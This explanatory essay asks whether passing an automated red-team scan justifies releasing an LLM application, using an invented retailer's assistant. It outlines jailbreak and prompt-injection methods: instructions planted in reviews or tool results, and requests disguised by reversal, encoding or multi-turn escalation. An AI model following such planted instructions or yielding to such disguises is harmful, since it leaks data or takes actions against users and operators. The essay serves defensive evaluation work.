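# Does passing a red-team scan before release justify deploying a generative AI application?

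## What a red-team scan does and what passing one is taken to show

A generative AI application sends its users' input to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more, and uses the output for tasks such as answering customers' questions, summarising contracts or moving money. The model can also produce abuse, disclose private records or carry out a stranger's instructions, so organisations look for such failures before release. One method is red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave. Skilled people can do this by hand, but it is slow and somewhat expensive. A scanner automates a version of it by sending many hostile prompts to the application, scoring the replies and reporting the share of attacks that succeeded. A team that sees a low share on its prototype will be inclined to release the application. Whether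 the low share justifies release depends on what the scanner did and on what the team takes the figure to mean.

### The application and its prototype

An invented furniture retailer wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about orders and issue small refunds. The assistant is built around a model, which the retailer most likely rents from another company. Developers add four other parts. The system prompt is a set of instructions that goes before every conversation, such as "help customers of this shop" and "never discuss another customer's order". Retrieved documents are passages from the returns policy or product sheets that the application looks up for each question. Tools are functions such as "find this order" or "refund this amount". The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software executes it. Filters are separate checks that block some incoming messages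 and some outgoing replies. An application whose model takes actions through tools is called an agent.

When a customer asks about a late sofa, the application combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the retrieved passages into one long text, which the model continues. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues again until there is a reply to show. Because everything reaches the model as text, nothing reliably distinguishes the retailer's instructions from words that a stranger wrote. A customer can therefore try to get the model to ignore its safeguards, and a prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Someone else can hide instructions in material that the application will later read, such as a product review, so that the model follows them as if the customer had given them. This is called prompt injection,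 and the customer whose question triggers it may know nothing about it. For this reason, OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a foundation for software security, advises testers of agents to begin by listing every route by which outside text enters: user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

The retailer first builds a prototype. Five colleagues use it, the orders in its database are made up, and the refund tool writes to a test ledger. The live application, which developers call production, has thousands of customers, real addresses, a connection to the payment system and documents that staff change every week. A flaw that is harmless in the prototype may do serious damage in production. Teams scan the prototype because it is available before release and a successful attack on it hurts nobody. Some teams release an application without scanning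 it first. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, begins with a team that has already shipped an internal chatbot when the security department asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. This is an illustration rather than survey evidence, but it is plausible enough to show why teams use a scanner that one person can run in an afternoon.

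### What happens during a scan

Three tools will serve as examples. The chip maker NVIDIA maintains garak, a free scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it with the network scanner Nmap, which sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what they send back; garak does the same with prompts and replies. Its latest release is version 0.17.0 of September 2026, according to *Garak Evaluar*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is an open-source framework for security professionals and engineers, who assemble their own attacks from its components. It reached version 1.0.0 in July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is a scanner that offers PyRIT's attacks as a ready-made service inside Foundry, the company's platform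 for building AI applications. Microsoft launched it in April 2025, and the documentation for the classic version of Foundry still labels it a "public preview", with no service-level agreement.

A scan starts from seed prompts, each stating something the application should not do. Microsoft supplies a curated set for each of four kinds of content: hateful or unfair, sexual, violent, and related to self-harm. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) added three agent-specific risks. The scanner can now test whether an agent leaks sensitive data, performs actions the developer has prohibited, or fails to keep to its assigned task and rules. For prohibited actions, it generates test cases from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from a list of forbidden or high-risk operations, which a person must confirm before the run. Garak's range is wider and less tailored. Its maintainers count about a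 hundred probes, each a set of prompts aimed at one weakness, and tens of thousands of prompts in all. Some probes test for toxic language or training data that the model repeats word for word, others for malicious code or software packages that do not exist.

Most current models refuse a plainly worded harmful request, so the scanner next transforms the seeds. It may spell the request backwards, encode it, replace letters with look-alikes, put it into the past tense or wrap it in a stock jailbreak. In Microsoft's example, a model refuses a question about how to rob a bank but may answer it when the characters are reversed. Other strategies spread an attack over several turns of conversation and escalate it slightly with each one. To test for prompt injection, Microsoft's scanner asks the agent an innocent question and uses a mock tool call to give it an email or document containing a planted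 attack.

The scanner then sends the prompts and collects the replies. garak's *FAQ* explains that it gathers several replies to each prompt because a model's output varies by chance between attempts, so a single test "isn't very informative".

A judge decides which replies count as successful attacks. In garak, most judges (which it calls "detectors") either run a classifier over the reply or search it for words that should or should not be there. They produce a score, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit by default, according to garak's *Scan evaluation* page. Microsoft's scanner uses language models as judges. Either kind of judge can record a harmless reply as a successful attack or miss an attack that worked.

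From the judge's decisions comes the headline figure, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks attempted

Suppose the retailer's scan has 200 seed prompts and sends each in its plain form and in four disguises, which makes 1,000 prompts, and collects five replies to each. The judge marks 15 of the 5,000 replies as successes, so the attack success rate is 0.3%. If the retailer had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 1%, the prototype passes. But this rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across prompts. They may come from three prompts that worked every time or from 15 prompts that each worked once in five tries. Garak's *Reporting* page warns that the pooled rate "understates real risk", since an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Garak now also prints the share of prompts that got through at least once in the given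 number of attempts. With three successful prompts that share is again 0.3%, but with 15 it is 1.5%, and the prototype would fail if the retailer applied its 1% limit to this figure.

The scan ends with a report. Microsoft's scorecard breaks the results down by risk category and attack difficulty, and a developer can open it to read each prompt beside its reply. Garak produces a log of every prompt, reply and score, along with grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Some of these grades are relative, meaning they compare the target with a collection of other recent models. Garak's *Calibration* page notes that a target can therefore do badly in absolute terms and still earn an excellent relative score if the other models did badly too.

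None of this defines a pass for the scan as a whole. The garak summary marks a row of results as failed if there is even one bad reply, and shows the failure rate, so a team that counts a 0.3% failure rate as a pass is applying its own limit. The garak FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. It explains that a higher pass rate is better than a lower one, but that scores from different probes have no common scale. The maintainers also expect the same target's scores to fall from one version of garak to the next, because contributors keep adding harder probes. A pass therefore means little to anyone who doesn't also know the version, the probes and the limit.

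### What Microsoft claims, and what it concedes

Microsoft ties the scan to release more closely than garak's developers do. The launch announcement, *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (Thigpen, 2025), offers teams a scorecard to "help you decide if the system is ready for deployment", and the documentation repeats the phrase. Microsoft recommends scans during design (when a team is choosing a model), during development, and before deployment. Small runs on a developer's own machine suit the prototype. *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)* proposes larger runs before deployment that combine more attacks with more categories of risk. A later addition lets staff start a scan without writing code, which Microsoft recommends for rapid prototyping and for "non-technical stakeholders" who need a quick run for compliance and governance.

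Microsoft claims only that the scorecard helps with the decision, not that it settles it. Thigpen also calls trustworthy AI a continuous practice and "not a one-time checkbox", and reports that the best strategies Microsoft has seen use automated tools to bring up possible risks, which human experts then analyse. When it announced PyRIT, Microsoft stated that automation does not replace manual probing. Microsoft also quotes a customer, an executive at the software company Blue Yonder, who praises the scanner for finding security risks early enough to fix them. This testimonial has no bearing on how much a pass is worth as evidence, because a pass means that the scan found little or nothing. Microsoft's wording makes it easy to infer "ready" from "no successful attacks", though Microsoft never quite draws that conclusion itself.

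Microsoft also lists the scanner's limitations, and the list deserves more attention than it probably gets from a team with a release date:

- All the sensitive data and all the planted attack material in a run are synthetic, and Microsoft concedes that they do not represent the distribution of real data.
- The mock tools can only fetch synthetic data. They do not imitate what a real tool does when an agent calls it. In the retailer's case, the scan could show that the assistant blurts out an invented address, but much less about what follows when the assistant sends a refund request to a working payment system.
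- Microsoft cannot yet offer a fully sealed environment for the tests, so it restrains the attacks in order to avoid effects on the outside world.
- The runs represent an adversarial population only. No part of a run observes ordinary people with ordinary requests, who will make up nearly all of the retailer's customers.
- Language models do the scoring, so the same run can come out differently twice. Microsoft warns of false positives and advises teams to review the results before they act on them.

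The last warning covers only false positives, which are harmless replies that the judge counts as successful attacks. They make an application look worse than it is and take the team some time to review. For anyone relying on a pass, the warning is incomplete because Microsoft's list omits false negatives, the successful attacks that the judge fails to count, which can let a flawed application pass. Review is also less likely to catch these, because people tend to check the handful of replies that the judge has flagged rather than the thousands it has cleared.

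Coverage is also limited in other ways. Microsoft's four content categories cover only text. Rubinlake finds that garak has only a few prompt-injection cases for applications that retrieve documents and a single probe for agents. That probe, added in version 0.15.0 in May 2026, attacks the tools that the target exposes.

### Confidence and justification

People who argue about scans often conflate the claim that a pass gives confidence with the claim that it justifies release. A pass gives confidence if it lowers the probability that the application has a flaw, but it justifies release only if the remaining risk is acceptable given the stakes.

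Some invented figures show how. Suppose that 30% of applications like the retailer's have a certain serious flaw: with the right wording, a customer can get the assistant to reveal other people's orders. Suppose further that the scan catches 80% of the applications with this flaw and passes 90% of those without it. Of 1,000 such applications, 300 have the flaw, and 60 of these slip through. The other 700 are sound, and 630 of them pass. That makes 690 passes, of which 60 are mistaken:

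P(flaw | pass) = (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.087

A pass thus lowers the chance of the flaw from 30% to about 9%, which is a real gain. Anyone who thinks scans are only for show has to explain which of the three figures is wrong.

The 80% is the figure most open to doubt. If the scan catches only 40% of flawed applications, the chance of a flaw after a pass is 22%. If it catches 10%, the chance stays at 30%, because the scan then fails flawed applications no more often than sound ones. A pass also leaves the chance unchanged for any kind of flaw the scan does not test. Suppose the retailer's assistant also has a 30% chance of a fault that makes it refund the same order twice when a customer repeats a request. No prompt in the scan touches refunds, so applications with the fault pass as often as those without it, and the chance of the fault is still 30% after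 a pass. It might be slightly lower if careless teams tend to produce both flaws, since a pass is then some sign of a careful team, but it would be rash to count on this. If the two flaws are independent, the chance that the assistant has at least one of them falls from 51% before the scan to 36% after a pass. Most of that remaining risk comes from the refund fault, which the 9% does not include.

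A scan report does not contain the 80% or the 90%. The closest figure is the confidence interval that garak prints around an attack success rate. This interval covers the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of replies. It allows for the judge's mistakes only if someone has measured the judge's error rates; otherwise it is calculated as if the judge were perfect. Even measured error rates apply to single replies, not to how often the whole scan catches a flawed application. To measure that, a team would have to run the scan on applications whose flaws it already knows.

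Even if a pass does lower the probability of the flaw from 30% to about 9%, whether that justifies release depends on how much the flaw would cost. Suppose release is worth $50,000 to the retailer and the flaw would cost L. Judged by expected loss alone, release makes sense when the probability of the flaw times L is less than $50,000. If L is $20,000, because the assistant sees nothing more private than delivery dates, the expected loss is $6,000 before the scan and under $2,000 after it, so release made sense even without the scan. If L is $2 million, because the assistant can read payment records, the same pass lowers the expected loss from $600,000 to about $174,000, which is still more than release is worth. The pass changes the right decision only when L is between roughly $167,000 and $575,000. Below that range the retailer should release even without a scan, and above it a pass on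 this scan doesn't justify release.

This calculation is crude because it treats harm to customers as a cost to the company, and no amount of revenue would justify some harms. But it shows that the decision to release depends on what a successful attack exposes, which a scorecard can't capture. The attack success rate is the same whether the assistant gives out delivery dates or payment records, so no limit on that rate, even zero, is enough by itself to decide whether to release.

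### The premises between a pass and a release

A team can infer from a passed scan that little risk remains in the live application only if several conditions hold, most of which the retailer example assumed. The 80% figure depends on a judge that recognises a successful attack and a scan with enough attempts to provoke one. The example also assumed that the flaw was of a kind the scan's prompts could bring out and its judge could see, and that customers would use the same application that passed. Microsoft's list of limitations already gives reasons to doubt that the scoring is reliable, that the test inputs resemble real ones, and that the tested system resembles the live one.

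The premises also have to hold together. A team that was 90% sure of each of five premises, and had no reason to think that they stood or fell as a group, would be only 59% sure of all five. And a team that had established every one of them would still need to weigh the remaining risk against the stakes, for which it needs evidence that no scan supplies. Set out in full, the premises are these:

1. The scoring is correct. Where the judge recorded a failed attack, the attack did fail.
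2. The sample is sufficient. The scan made enough attempts for a count of zero, or close to it, to mean that failures will also be rare across the far larger number of conversations in production.
3. The inputs are representative. The scan's prompts resemble what attackers and ordinary users will send.
4. The system is the same. The application that the team releases has the model, instructions, data, tools and permissions of the prototype that passed.
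5. The harms are visible. Whatever could go seriously wrong would show in a reply that the judge scores.

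## Whether the scanner recognises a successful attack

A judge can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a successful attack (a false negative). The judge in the retailer's scan raises a false alarm if it flags a polite refusal for repeating a customer's swear word. It misses a successful attack if it clears a reply that apologises and then gives out a stranger's address.

Only missed successes directly undermine a pass, so anyone who relies on a pass needs to know what share of harmful replies the judge catches. False alarms do some indirect damage, because staff who have dismissed twenty in a row will probably look less closely at the next flag. They can also offset missed successes in the total, so an inaccurate judge can still give an accurate estimate of how many attacks succeeded.

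### A nearly correct rate with eight harmful replies behind it

Take an invented scan with 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 60% of the harmful replies, which is 12, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, which is about 10. It reports about 22 successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

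Here that is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.022, so the scan reports 2.2% when the true rate is 2%. The two rates are close only because the missed harmful replies and the false alarms nearly cancel in the total. Eight harmful replies are still among the 978 that the judge cleared, and nobody has a reason to review them. The judge's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because 18 errors in 1,000 replies is 98.2% accuracy, and a judge that cleared everything would have scored 98%.

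The team reads the 22 flagged replies, discards the 10 false alarms, fixes the causes of the other 12 and scans again. The 12 are gone, and the team sets aside the few false alarms that come back. The scorecard is now clean, but the application still produces the eight harmful replies that the judge missed. A judge that misses harmful replies also weakens any statistical limit that the team computes from a count of zero.

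The example assumes that the judge misses the same replies twice. If each miss were random, the probability that all eight would go undetected in a second scan would be 0.4 to the eighth power, or less than one in a thousand. But a judge that searches for fixed phrases always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and judges built on language models tend to miss the same kinds of reply, as the evidence below shows. The fix might also happen to remove some of the eight, if they had the same cause as the 12, but the team could not tell from the scorecard whether it had.

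### How often garak's judges are wrong

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much garak's results depend on the judge. They ran version 0.13.2 three times each against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each run used up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories, and the runs produced about 23,000 replies in total. Garak's default judges, which mostly apply fixed rules such as searching for a phrase, scored every reply. A language model, Grok 4.1, then scored the same replies using a general description of what counts as a successful attack.

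The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. They disagreed on 97% of replies in a category called Misleading and on 1.3% in one called Continuation. Both judges scored the same replies, so in the categories with the most disagreement, the attack success rate depended mostly on which judge was used.

A disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. It received the goal of the attack, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier verdicts. Averaged over the 22 categories, the default judges agreed with the verifier 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The default judges' agreement varied widely by category, from 2% in Misleading and 21% in the category that asks for malware to 99% or more in two others. In the middle of the range, it was about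 79%.

These accuracies depend on the verifier. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and the labels matched the verifier's on 93% of them, so each average could be off by roughly seven points in either direction. The default judges would still be less accurate, with 79% at best against 82% at worst. Erez and colleagues left out three categories, but this makes little difference, because even perfect scores in them would raise the default average only to about 76%. Garak's judges may have improved in later versions.

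How much a pass can be trusted depends on how the default judges' errors divide into false alarms and missed successes, which Erez and colleagues do not report. They give this split only for the verifier, which raised 10 false alarms and missed 4 successes in the 200 hand-labelled replies. Their opening example is a false alarm, in which a keyword judge counts a refusal as a successful attack, but one example does not show how common false alarms were. The study is good evidence that garak's default rates were unreliable, but not that they were too low. If nearly all the errors were false alarms, a pass would be safer than it looks. If a judge flagged nothing, however, it raised no false alarms, so any error it made was a missed success.

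An earlier paper, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), compared garak and PyRIT with two other tools, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and found error rates in detecting successful attacks of up to 37%, the figure for garak. The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable. The comparison left out every reply whose outcome was ambiguous, so the judges would probably have done worse on a full set.

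Brokman and colleagues describe five errors in detail, and four of them are successful attacks that the judge missed. In one, a chatbot says it is willing to produce unethical content, and the judge treats the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. In another, the judge searches for a name followed by a colon, but the reply leaves out the colon. In a third, a language-model judge identifies that half of a reply explains how to hide one's tracks online, but clears the whole reply because the other half contains a refusal. Brokman and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so four out of five does not estimate the share of errors that are missed successes. The study is useful as history, but all four tools have changed since 2024. The 2026 study is not an independent replication, because both studies come from Fujitsu and share two authors.

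### Missed successes and false alarms counted separately

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study unconnected with Fujitsu, gives the split that the garak study lacks, though for other judges. The researchers attacked two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, by adding computer-generated strings to harmful requests. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 harmful. Eight judges then scored the same replies. Three were ready-made classifiers, four were the language model GPT-4o with different instructions, and one counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 37 phrases typical of refusals.

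| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 65 |
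| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 47 |

The fifth judge is a real case like the invented example. It reports 48 successes, which is the true number, but misses a third of the harmful replies. OpenAI Moderation reports ten too many and misses 35 of the 48 harmful replies. A team that saw only the last column could not have told the good judges from the bad ones.

The misses were also concentrated in replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were of this kind. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses. A rescan with the same judge would very likely miss these replies again. Wan and colleagues also tried a ninth judge, which looks for toxic language. It flagged three replies, none of them among the 48 harmful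 ones. With this judge, the models would have passed under the retailer's limit of 1%, even though they gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time.

One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than the truth. Other annotators would change some of the counts, but hardly enough to eliminate the difference between 3 misses and 35.

Some judges miss very few harmful replies. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, checked a language-model judge against human labels on 500 replies. The judge raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 of 186 harmful replies. In one set of replies in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of past sessions, another judge raised 112 false alarms and missed 2 of 177 harmful replies. With a judge like these, the first premise would hold almost completely, and a pass would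 be stronger evidence than the judge's overall accuracy suggests, because most of the judge's errors are false alarms.

A judge can also miss harmful replies. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful replies in a hand-checked sample of 270 and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 replies. Its figures imply that roughly 195 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a text-matching judge labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

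The best-known kind of finding against judges has little bearing on whether a pass can be trusted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges were only slightly better than chance at classifying the replies that attacks produced, and that their false alarms inflate attack success rates. But people labelled only the replies that a first judge had flagged, because labelling the rest would have cost too much. The study therefore measures false alarms well but provides little evidence about harmful replies that judges clear.

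### What a pass mark is a mark of

Counting misses requires first agreeing on which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that red-teaming studies often skip this step. They say an attack success rate estimates something definite only relative to a threat model, a set of goals that attackers might pursue, and a criterion for success. The scan's prompts stand in for the goals, and its judge stands in for the criterion. If nobody has stated the criterion, the judge's accuracy is undefined, because there is nothing to compare its verdicts with.

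Their paper is about comparing one system or attack with another. Applying a pass mark is also a comparison, between a measured rate and a fixed limit, so the requirement applies there too. If the retailer accepts any rate up to 1%, it has to be able to say what that is a percentage of.

The meaning of a scan's success rate depends partly on what its prompts request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in the study's political activities category. A low success rate on such prompts mostly shows that the model refuses harmless questions. Adding easy prompts can also turn a fail into a pass. If the retailer's scan finds 15 successes in 1,000 replies and the team adds 1,000 crude requests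 that the model always refuses, the rate falls from 1.5% to 0.75% and the application passes without any repairs.

The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In one reply that Wan and colleagues collected, Llama 3 answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Without a stated criterion, it is hard to call either pair mistaken. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Even with one judge and one set of scores, the cutoff can decide the result. When the GPT-4o judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did. If the scan allowed a rate of up to 2%, the same replies would fail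 under the first cutoff and pass under the second.

The threat model must also specify how many tries an attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. A limit on the success rate of a single try is therefore different from a limit on the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once.

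Their formula also implies that when a team scans, fixes and scans again, the reported rate can change even if the true rate does not. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes a different mix of errors on each. A fix can also change the mix of errors. Suppose the retailer tells its assistant to apologise whenever a question touches on personal data. The list of refusal phrases that Wan and colleagues used includes "Sorry", so a judge with that list would count a reply as a refusal even if it apologised and then printed the address. The reported rate would fall after the fix even though customers' addresses were no safer.

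The retailer should therefore write down the attackers, goals, success criterion, cutoff and number of tries before it sets a limit, and use the same judge with the same instructions in every scan. If any of these changes, the old limit no longer applies.

### Checking the judge

A second judge is the cheapest check. In the garak study, rescoring every reply with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15. In the invented example, a second judge that also caught 60% of harmful replies would leave about three of the eight undetected, if its misses were independent of the first judge's. If it missed the same replies as the first judge, all eight would remain undetected. This is a concern because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were consistently wrong.

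When several judges are used to test a pass, it is safer to have a person read every reply that any judge flags than to take a vote, because two judges that miss a harmful reply outvote one that catches it. In the data from Wan and colleagues, all eight judges cleared 918 of the 1,040 replies, which leaves 122 for a person to read. Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three of the 48 harmful replies, so the 918 contain at most three, and a person reading the other 122 would have found at least 45.

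Hand-labelled samples are the only check here that doesn't depend on another model's judgement, and they must include replies that the judge scored as safe. A team that reads only flagged replies can measure the judge's false alarms but not how many harmful replies it missed. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 978 cleared replies would have a 58% chance of including at least one of the eight harmful ones, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance. At a minute per reply, reading 300 takes five hours. Reading all 978 takes about two working days, which may be worth it for a scan this small, but garak sends tens of thousands of prompts, too many for a team to read every reply. The team can take part of the sample from the riskiest categories, or from replies on which two judges disagree, as long as it also draws some at random from those that both cleared.

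Human judges also make mistakes. The two safety experts who labelled the 270 replies in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed well but far from perfectly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that most practitioners still trusted human judgement more than automated scoring, but that the field has no agreed standards for choosing annotators. A written criterion helps, though Wan and colleagues noticed that their annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Answers about the retailer's refund rules are easier to judge, because its own staff can recognise a wrong one.

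Choosing a judge for each category gives more accuracy for the same money. Erez and colleagues replaced garak's default judges with Grok one at a time, starting with the categories where Grok had the largest advantage. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to about 82% for 15 cents a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 judges replaced and fell slightly when they replaced the rest, because the default judges were better in four categories. In one of these, which tests whether a model repeats memorised text, the default judge scored 88% and Grok 79%. Exact matching suits a harm that consists of particular words. The retailer could put an invented customer with an unusual address into its test database and search every reply for that address, though the search would miss a reply that spelled the address backwards.

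Other categories need a judge that can assess meaning, and for some no automated judge is good enough yet. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. If the retailer sells sofas on credit, a judge that does well on violent content may still clear a reply that misstates the loan terms. Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner should count as a test for a type of attack only if its judge reaches a minimum accuracy on that type. For a release decision, the minimum should apply to the share of harmful replies the judge catches, because when harmful replies are rare, a judge can be highly accurate without catching any of them.

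## What zero recorded failures says about use at scale

If the retailer scans its prototype and the judge counts no successful attacks, the result rules out high success rates. How high depends on the number of attempts and how they relate to one another. It is easiest to start with assumptions that favour the scan, namely that the judge makes no mistakes, the attempts are independent, and real attacks after release come from the same distribution as the scan's prompts.

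### The bound after a clean scan

Let p be the probability that an attack drawn at random succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 1 in 23,000, so a clean scan of that size is strong evidence against a rate of 1%. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have produced the clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

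upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 attempts with no recorded failures, the bound is 0.3%. If the live assistant receives 5,000 hostile attempts a month, passing the scan is compatible with an average of up to 15 successful attacks a month.

| Clean independent attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes a month still compatible with the pass |
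|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 148 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.005 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a scan can easily miss a rate well below the limit. If one attack in 1,000 works, the retailer will face about five successful attacks a month, yet a scan of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of recording no failures.

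The formula also gives the size of scan that a team needs. If the team would accept one success in a given period, it needs about three clean attempts for every real attempt in that period. The retailer, which gets 5,000 attempts a month, needs 15,000 clean attempts if it would accept one success a month and 180,000 if it would accept one a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean attempts. The retailer does not need that many, since at that rate it would have one success in 17 years, but an application that attracts a million hostile attempts a day would have one every day.

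A clean result at that scale is also hard to get. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag 30,000 of three million, and people would have to review them all before the count could be zero. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had about 1.3 million real conversations to work with, but still expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%.

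The probability that the rate is below 0.3% depends on what the team had reason to believe before the scan, so it is not necessarily 95%. A team that had thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would get almost the same limit. But a team that already expected a rate near one in 10,000 would learn very little, because a clean scan of 1,000 is nearly as likely at half or twice that rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this point to argue against dismissing red-team suites altogether. Kaur compares how probable a clean result is under two candidate failure rates. A run of 1,000 clean attempts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 150 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.6 to 1. A suite needs 299 independent prompts to give a system with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing cleanly, and seven of the eight published suites in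 Kaur's audit have at least that many. For a 0.1% failure rate, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. A clean scan of ordinary size is therefore good evidence against common failures, and the retailer can reasonably conclude that its assistant fails on fewer than one attack in fifty.

A team that lets an application pass with some successful attacks needs to interpret the result with the same care. If the retailer accepts a success rate of up to 1% and finds ten successes in 1,000 attempts, the application just passes, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the retailer could allow at most four successes in 1,000 attempts.

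### Missed successes and related prompts

An imperfect judge raises the bound. If it catches a share c of successful attacks, the scan limits only the rate of caught successes, c × p, so the bound on p is the original one divided by c. With a judge that catches 63% of successes, 0.3% becomes about 0.48%, or 24 successes a month. Of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of 48 harmful replies, which would raise the bound only to 0.32%, while OpenAI Moderation caught 13, which would raise it to 1.1%. This correction assumes that c is the same for every kind of attack. For a kind that the judge never recognises, c is zero and a clean scan sets no bound.

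Dependence between prompts can matter much more. Scanners make many prompts out of few seeds, and an assistant that refuses one disguised request for a stranger's address is likely to refuse the next disguise too. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 seeds in 20 variants each. Survey statisticians describe the similarity within such groups by a correlation ρ. It is 0 if variants of one seed are no more alike in outcome than unrelated prompts, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m variants per seed, the usual correction is

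effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If we assume for illustration that ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.3% to 2%, or up to about 100 successful attacks a month. If the judge also detects only 63% of successful attacks, the bound rises to 3.2%, or about 160 a month.

Kaur warns against treating this as exact. The correction adjusts the spread of an estimate, and 149 is not a count of real trials, so Kaur recommends modelling the grouping directly. One standard model, the beta-binomial, gives each seed its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ again at 0.3, the bound is about 1%. A different model, in which most seeds never work and each variant of the few that do works about 30% of the time, gives 1.8%. Knowing the correlation is therefore not enough to determine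 the bound, but all three calculations put it at several times the 0.3% implied by counting prompts.

The retailer can't estimate the correlation ρ from its clean scan, because the estimate depends on whether successful attacks cluster under a few seeds, and the application refused all thousand prompts. The team needs other data, such as an earlier scan in which some attacks succeeded, or results from running the same prompts against a weaker model, though the correlation may differ between systems. The cautious alternative is to count only the seeds, which gives 50 trials and a bound of 5.8%.

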